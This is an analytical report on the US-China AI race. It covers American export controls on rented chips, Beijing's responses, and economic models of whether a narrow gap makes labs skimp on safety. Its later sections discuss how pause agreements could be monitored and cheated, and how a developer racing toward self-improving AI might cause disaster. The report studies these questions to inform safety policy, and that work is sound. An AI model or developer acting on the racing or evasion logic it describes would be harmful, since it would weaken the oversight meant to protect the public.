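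BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that data centres count as one if their operators link them to share work. A Chinese lab therefore cannot legally avoid the limit by splitting a training run among linked sites that are each just below it.

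The rule also requires licences for all advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rules on rented computing power do not cover the recommendation systems of shops and social media. Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Washington may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. The BIS document that set these rules also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, although licences for third countries had been one of that rule's central ideas.

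The new rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November. BIS's press release is dated 15 November, Morrison Foerster says BIS filed the text on 16 November, and some news sites reported that the rule applied immediately. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way could finish by 21 December under certain conditions.

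The rule affected business immediately. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

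Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would address this by making clear that export law covers some remote use of chips located there.

### How much of this was about Kimi K3?

American officials linked K3 to rented chips within a week of its announcement, when Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned servers in Thailand. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* shows that a small group of officials was preparing such a rule by late August. This is the closest match in the record between a Chinese advance, a complaint about how the company achieved it, and a control that addressed the complaint.

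However, people in Washington had wanted to close the gap for years before K3. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that the House passed the revised bill in January 2026, six months before K3. Industry groups and foreign governments resisted it. K3 may have given officials a better argument for closing the gap.

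Most of the other threats made in July led to much less. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported the threat of sanctions on 21 July. The day before, Axios reported that some officials wanted to revive efforts to impose a de facto ban on foreign open-source models, while others in the debate feared the effect on competition. American companies were using Chinese models because the models were cheaper and, after K3, nearly as good. Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw the reported plan as a sign that Washington feared losing its technological dominance.

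The split did not produce a general ban. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report that called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, they recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives. Even these committed critics did not call for barring every American company from using the models. On 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, as forthcoming legislation. The main measure the government had enacted was the rule on rented computing power.

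### The Nvidia affair

The timing of that rule has another explanation. In the week before its release, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping restricted chips reach China, and ABC News calls Alice Huang a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia reinstated its chief executive later in November, and he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

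The affair seems to have affected who won an argument over chip exports inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, but that Commerce had stood in the way. BIS (2026) announced that its own rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot, former State Department official Chris McGuire told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

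Commerce also needed to answer its critics. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the rule could help it do so, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers mention predictions that Congress would scrutinise the administration closely.

K3 probably made the rule a higher priority, and the affair probably led officials to publish it. They had begun work on it more than two months before Huang resigned, so the affair cannot explain why they wanted the rule, though it may well explain why Commerce lost. Without the affair, the rule might have stalled, as the blacklisting of DeepSeek did.

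Smuggling is another motive for the controls, and it overlaps with the fear of catch-up. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to a million chips. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there, because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it was first shipped.

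Legal trade through a third country can produce that discrepancy, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are so expensive. However, they sell data on the chip industry, and much of their evidence is private. If their estimate is even roughly right, officials had good reason to tighten enforcement in South-East Asia whether or not Moonshot had released K3. But officials cared about chips reaching China largely because they feared what Chinese companies could build with them.

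### How Beijing answered

China has used two kinds of countermeasure. The first exploits American dependence on Chinese minerals. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced a new package of chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Beijing's rare-earth controls of October 2025 were much more powerful, and Washington suspended its affiliates rule within five weeks.

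Beijing also discourages Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington is willing to sell. Becher notes that China warned them against buying American chips after Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20. Beijing reacted similarly to the H200 decision. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small sales of the chip to China, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. Chinese-made chips have since taken more than half of the market.

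Huawei gained customers because of Washington's restrictions and kept them after the restrictions were lifted. If Beijing believes that Washington can withdraw a licence at any time, it has reason to keep building a domestic industry even when relations are friendly. China's side of the escalation cycle therefore looks less likely to reverse than the American side. The AI export controls that Beijing drafted in October 2026 add another instrument, but they are fairly mild so far because they provide automatic licences for open-source technology.

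### A ratchet in some instruments

The American record looks more orderly when the kinds of control are considered separately, because three of them have tightened or held, with one lapse. Washington tightened its limits on chipmaking equipment in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and none of the four loosenings removed them, although the suspended affiliates rule would have made them harder to evade. It has also kept refusing to allow sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. Controls on what those companies can use abroad tightened in 2023, became uncertain in 2025 and became stricter than before in November 2026.

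Washington has tightened and then loosened its controls on direct sales of somewhat older chips. It blocked the H20 and released it within three months, and since January 2026 it has been willing to license the H200, which is faster than chips it blocked in 2022. Commerce stopped adding companies to the Entity List in October 2025 to avoid provoking Beijing. Bans on Chinese open models have mostly been discussed but not adopted.

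Chinese advances seem to have provided arguments for tighter chip controls, while trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying determined how many of the new controls survived. The escalation view is right that a close follower makes Washington want more controls. It is worse at predicting which ones Washington keeps, partly because it leaves out the follower's ability to retaliate and the leader's wish to sell.

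BIS will review licence applications under the November rule case by case, the same standard it adopted for the H200, so it could approve most of the data centres that apply before 17 February or almost none. Trump and Xi could also bargain over the rule, as they did over the affiliates rule a year earlier.

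## Whether a narrow gap makes rivals race harder

The argument for chip controls is strongest if a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. Events since 2024 don't show whether it is, because nobody knows how companies and governments would have behaved with a wider gap. Economists have modelled such races since the 1980s. In their models, rivals for a single prize try hardest when they are level, but rivals who benefit from each other's research have less reason to do their own.

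### Patent races and leaky research

In a patent race, companies spend money on research until one reaches a fixed goal and takes the whole prize. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which luck affects progress and the companies respond to each other along the way. In their model, the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

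A narrow gap can make rivals race harder because effort matters most when the result is in doubt. Suppose some extra spending would raise a company's chance of winning from 50 to 62 per cent if it were level with its rival. The same spending might raise the chance from 2 to 3 per cent for a company far behind, and from 98 to 99 per cent for one far ahead, so neither would have much reason to spend it.

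In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out unless it has some hope of becoming the favourite. In AI, a new method could let a follower jump ahead.

Laboratory tests support only part of this theory. Zizzo (2002), in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty*, had people play the Harris and Vickers race. The gap between players mostly did not affect their spending as the theory predicted, and leaders spent no more than followers fairly close behind. But Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort was highest among tied players.

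Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, studied companies that do research to lower their costs, with no finish line. Some of each company's findings leak out and lower its rivals' costs. A company that pays for all of its research but shares the benefit has less reason to do it. But progress may slow less than spending, because leaks also spare the industry from paying for the same discovery twice.

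Suppose an advance is worth $10 billion to a state for its own use and another $40 billion if its rival goes without. If nothing leaks, the state would pay up to $50 billion for it. If copying wipes out nine-tenths of the $40 billion, the state would pay only up to $14 billion. This restates the earlier argument about a short lead. Economists have found large spillovers in many industries, but they have not agreed on whether companies spend less on research as a result. A company may need to do its own research to use what leaks from others.

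Harris and Vickers vary the gap between rivals and assume no knowledge leaks between them, while Spence varies how much leaks. Fast following in AI involves both a narrower gap and more leakage, so which effect is stronger depends on what the rivals are competing for.

| | Patent race | Spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals want | One prize for whoever is first | Better products or lower costs, year after year |
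| Effect of a rival's research | Brings defeat closer | Also makes one's own research cheaper |
| What changes effort | It rises as the gap narrows | It falls as more leaks out |
| When it fits AI | Being first brings a lasting advantage, and the method stays secret | Models improve in steps, and rivals soon copy each step |

The spillover model fits the AI systems that companies sell, since rivals reproduced o1 within months. The patent-race model would fit a project to build an AI that rapidly improves itself, if the developer could keep the method to itself and hold its lead.

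Leaks also have to be fast to slow the race. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs during the period in which AI takes over AI research. Three racing labs finish this period in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule on research. If every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. Gan expects real releases to slow labs less, because they come late and leave much out. The figures rest on an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but a lag of four to eight months is far from the immediate publication that slows labs in the model.

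### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

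A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ is the highest capability a team can have, and it sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 4, one point seldom makes up for a lack of skill. If μ is 1, the weakest team can match the strongest careful one by taking no precautions.

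Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, enmity is 1, and each team knows both numbers. The weaker team gains nothing if the stronger one succeeds, so it would give up every precaution for a chance to win, bringing its score to 1.2. The stronger team has to score just above that, so its safety level can be only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

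Suppose that each team knows only its own capability and that μ is 2. If both teams reason the same way, each does best by choosing a safety level of half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability were only 0.2, openness would be safer, because the leader would know it was 1.3 ahead and take every precaution. Under secrecy it would still run the 25 per cent risk.

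Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of teams, here with enmity at 1.

| Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing a rival's capability raises the danger here because the leader then cuts corners whenever its rival is close. A winner that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if that capability is low, and such a team seldom wins unless both are weak. The result depends on enmity, however. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk falls from 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when each also knows its rival's.

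The table also shows that the effect of a narrow gap depends heavily on how much rivals can gain by cutting corners on safety. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that safety demands would change the race by only 1 or 2 per cent implies that μ is very large. If that is right, even closely matched rivals would have little reason to skimp on safety.

### When luck decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add chance in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If two states score k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

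More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage from cutting corners then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is higher. When luck matters a lot, even closely matched rivals gain little from cutting corners, and openness stops weak states from taking risks in a race they cannot win.

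Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its satellite, and the United States launched one four months later. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, and no rival raced to match it. But secrecy made the missile race worse, because it reinforced the American belief in a "missile gap". These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it.

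They expect decisiveness to rise as researchers become more certain about how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the project. Showing that a new AI ability is possible, the "four minute mile" effect, probably raises decisiveness in the same way.

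In another version of the model, the loser also deploys its technology. This fits fast followers particularly well, since Chinese companies release their models whether or not they came first. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

A narrow gap is not more dangerous in every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Stafford and others, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Catching up could therefore increase the risk between mildly hostile rivals and reduce it between bitter ones.

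### More than two competitors

The United States and China each have several competing AI teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information, how much care the leader takes over safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. If OpenAI is just behind Anthropic, then in this model Anthropic takes the same care whether Moonshot trails by three months or eight.

That changes if the rivals differ in hostility, which the original model does not allow. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. Dividing each lead by the enmity gives safety levels of 0.5 and 0.33. The leader has to choose the lower level to hold off both, so its safety depends on the more distant rival. A shorter Chinese lag would then reduce safety even though an American company was closer.

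Catching up also adds serious competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school.

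The critical number of firms also matters for chip controls. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at that number. In a race with few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. Taking compute away from a competitor in such a race could therefore make it less careful.

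### An experiment with a race

These models work out what calculating players would do, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with real people. Pairs of participants recruited online played as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

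A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, reaching 60 or 90 per cent if they had played it in every round. A version added later had a maximum of 10 per cent.

Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each with a 10 per cent maximum, 27 with 60 per cent and 7 with 90 per cent. Players still chose Unsafe often in all three versions.

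The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk to influence the choice. The data supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made by 338 of the 471 people recruited.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. After choosing Safe, a player had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Position also seemed to matter. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

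The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's opening choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

A result is exploratory when researchers find it by searching data they already have. Searching through enough patterns will turn up some by chance, so such a result is a good reason to run a new experiment but a poor basis for policy. The game's rules also help explain the result. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, whereas an accident could hurt a real laboratory whether or not it was winning. The researchers also did not vary how close the races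 were, so they did not test whether near-equals behave worse than rivals far apart.

### Role-playing the race

Older evidence comes from role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. They report that theft of model weights or secrets was common but give no count, and they had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. A theft could abruptly narrow the gap. In the late stages, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, and a successful theft in the final turn often destabilised the game.

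Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the front-runner to stop it from reaching it. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the organisers offered that choice in almost every game. The players knew when a game was about to end and had victory conditions to meet, so they had more reason to gamble than a government would. The organisers had also designed the game and judged the results of players' moves.

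### When closeness calms and when it inflames

A narrow gap should calm rivals if an advance spreads before the leader gains enough from it to justify hurrying, if no single advance decides the contest, and if skipping precautions saves little time. Ordinary commercial models come fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. Yet American companies now release models several times as often as they did before 2025, even though rivals copy them. They may be competing for customers who will stay with them, or they may expect someone to eventually win the race outright, a possibility the spillover model leaves out.

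A narrow gap becomes dangerous if being first could bring a lasting advantage, both sides can see how to get there, and each would rather risk an accident than let the other win. A company that believed its next model could automate AI research might think these conditions held. The contest could therefore become dangerous even if the gap stayed the same.

Secrecy can reduce some dangers of a race and increase others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostile rivals with nearly equal capabilities take more care if neither can see how close the other is, which favours withholding AI models. But their model leaves out sabotage, and a government that suspects its rival of a large hidden lead has more reason to attack.

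## Whether near-equals can agree to slow down

Race models usually leave out the possibility that rivals agree to stop. Anthropic favours negotiating from a wide lead, which it thinks would give Americans more influence over how Chinese developers treat safety and help democracies get favourable terms. *Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, argues that talks about control should wait until Beijing has caught up.

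The essay recommends narrower deals in the meantime. Washington and Beijing would promise not to target each other's civilian infrastructure. If either country's model passed an agreed threshold, that country would observe a "defensive catch-up period". The United States could also offer some Chinese firms supervised access to Mythos, so they could find flaws in their own software, in exchange for Chinese restraint.

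The two claims are not exact opposites, because Anthropic is mainly concerned with the terms of a deal and the essay with whether the weaker side would sign one. The essay's evidence is a one-sentence comparison with the Soviet Union, while Anthropic makes a general argument about strength and influence. Two economic models published in autumn 2026 cover the problem in more detail.

### Enough time to answer a cheat

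Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. Either could cheat by secretly continuing to improve its AI. The agreement protects the leader only if the leader can discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

In the model, the follower's progress each month is:

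own research + δ × (F − F_B)

Here F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The diffusion term is zero once the follower catches up. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve.

Gan takes two numbers from the AI Futures Project: the follower is six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. For both to be true, diffusion must close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The 81 per cent therefore follows from two guesses, and nobody has measured it.

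Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because diffusion fades. A simpler version of the model shows how, with the follower's own research held constant and an initial gap of 100 points.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Points gained per month from diffusion | Points gained per month from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
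| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead may be too strict, because a follower's progress slows as it catches up. At first the follower moves fast enough to cover 100 points in six months. But the closer it gets, the less it has left to copy, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own work. In Gan's scenario, a leader six months ahead could stop for 12 months without losing first place, though its lead would be gone by then.

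The follower would catch up much faster if it had as much compute as the leader. Gan calculates that it would then need 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. This is less than its six-month lag because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress.

### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan gives each outcome an invented value for each country. Pausing together is worth 2.5, and racing each other is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival races gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as pausing together.

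Inspectors who have 12 months to find a secret programme can reach a 32 per cent chance of detecting it with fairly light monitoring. If they have only 4.4 months, they need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to reach the same chance. Each country gains 1.5 units by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. At the cost Gan assumes, an agreement is possible only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. A follower with equal compute would leave them less time than that, so no agreement with it could start. One could start if monitoring cost half as much.

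The window also shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that needed 12 months to overtake a frozen leader at the start would need 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, it would last about 25 months.

These periods are short compared with what some people propose. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

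If the two countries are exactly level, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement to slow down can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that such an agreement could last about 12 months if a country that cheated needed the equivalent of a year's full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but could never start if six months' worth were enough.

Gan's model therefore supports Anthropic in one respect, since a wider lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But a wider lead can also make the follower less willing to comply. The main example assumes that the two countries would share control equally if they raced. If the leader could instead expect 60 per cent, the follower would gain less from pausing and more from cheating, and the agreement would last less than three months.

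The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost. Gan also assumes that any overtaking is a serious loss. Yet in Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would still reach AI that surpasses top human experts later than the leader. Monitoring costs only money in the model, but real inspectors could expose military or commercial secrets.

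### Why a follower keeps going

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down out of self-interest, without a treaty. In their model, each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to full. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company's AI does at full speed. If the stronger company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

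Under pacing, companies that are tied at the limit of what is safe advance together, no faster than safety knowledge grows. A company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. The follower has little reason to slow down. The danger depends only on the stronger AI, so the follower can increase its profit by catching up without adding any risk.

Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and a company's profits rise at a rate of 2 per unit of its own progress and fall at a rate of 1 per unit of its rival's.

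| Effective risk of disaster from racing | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting pacing from a tie |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival always races |

When both companies slow down, each loses half a unit of its own progress, worth 1, but gains 0.5 from its rival's slowdown. The lower threshold is the net loss, 0.5. A company that slows down alone loses the full 1, which is the upper threshold.

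In the middle range, both companies would do better if both slowed down, but neither can achieve this alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down for a rival that never stops racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than one that races from the start. The outcome therefore depends on what each company expects the other to do.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can't see each other's current capabilities. Suppose each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, four months after building it. If safety knowledge is moving at half speed, a company that cheated could gain two months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. In the middle range, companies can then sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten it by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a research group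 that tests AI models, follow their internal work. The American companies have withheld models, so such delays do occur.

The two models give different results on parity because Gan studies how long a country has to respond to cheating, while Fudenberg and Koh study who gains from restraint. Near-equals have very little time to respond, but a company gains most from restraint after it has caught up. Gan's follower accepts a pause while six months behind partly because it expects an equal share of control if the countries race. Fudenberg and Koh's tied companies can trust each other more easily because, in the main version of their model, each sees the other's progress immediately.

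In both models, agreement between near-equals depends on good monitoring. The models differ more on a follower like China, which is four to eight months behind on broad tests. Gan's model allows a temporary agreement if monitoring is cheap enough. Fudenberg and Koh's model, if it applies to states, implies that the follower would keep going until it drew level. They wrote it about profit-maximising companies and suggest only in a footnote that it might also describe the United States and China.

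### From the first Soviet bomb to the first limits

The United States tried to negotiate from a very large lead in 1946, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international agency to control nuclear energy, after which Washington would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. That failure is evidence against Anthropic's claim, although relations were already deteriorating and Moscow was working on its own bomb.

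The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. President Truman announced the test in September, after an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from it. In October a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the government against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it to go ahead on 31 January 1950, days after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the first American bombs, confessed to spying for Moscow.

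The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their long-range nuclear forces until May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty restricting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of missile launchers for five years. By then the forces were roughly equal. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers.

Twenty-three years passed between the Soviet test and those agreements, a period that included the hydrogen bomb, the missile-gap scare and the Cuban crisis. Soviet catch-up in technology caused alarm long before the two sides agreed to limits. This fits the essay's claim that serious limits must wait for parity, but it also suggests that knowing how to build the same weapons is not enough. The Soviet Union needed years to build forces that could survive an attack, and both sides needed satellites, which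 from the 1960s let them count missile launchers without sending inspectors.

The two countries had reached smaller agreements in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground. A wide lead therefore did not rule out useful deals, though fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the lead to produce them.

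AI leaves less time for a similar process. Satellite images may reveal large data centres, but not what a model can do. If Gan's windows are even roughly right, governments would have only months to respond to a secret advance. The nuclear history is a single case, and other pressures, such as the cost of the arms race, also pushed both governments towards agreement by 1972.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

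In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow frontier development. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In July, employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

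The AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments continued despite the summer's quarrel over Kimi K3. After Xi visited the White House on 24 September, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The meeting left the competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

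Five days later Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with American companies and not with China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start".

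The accord is voluntary and does not slow anyone down. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, with companies policing themselves. If its outside evaluators gain real access, they could provide some of the monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, but only for American companies. Around the same time, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

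Officials nevertheless kept negotiating. By late October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But two days before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

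Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Washington's rule on rented computing power appeared in the Federal Register. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement, but one news aggregator's report is weak evidence, and "minimum guardrails" may refer to little more than the dialogue and the incident channel. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

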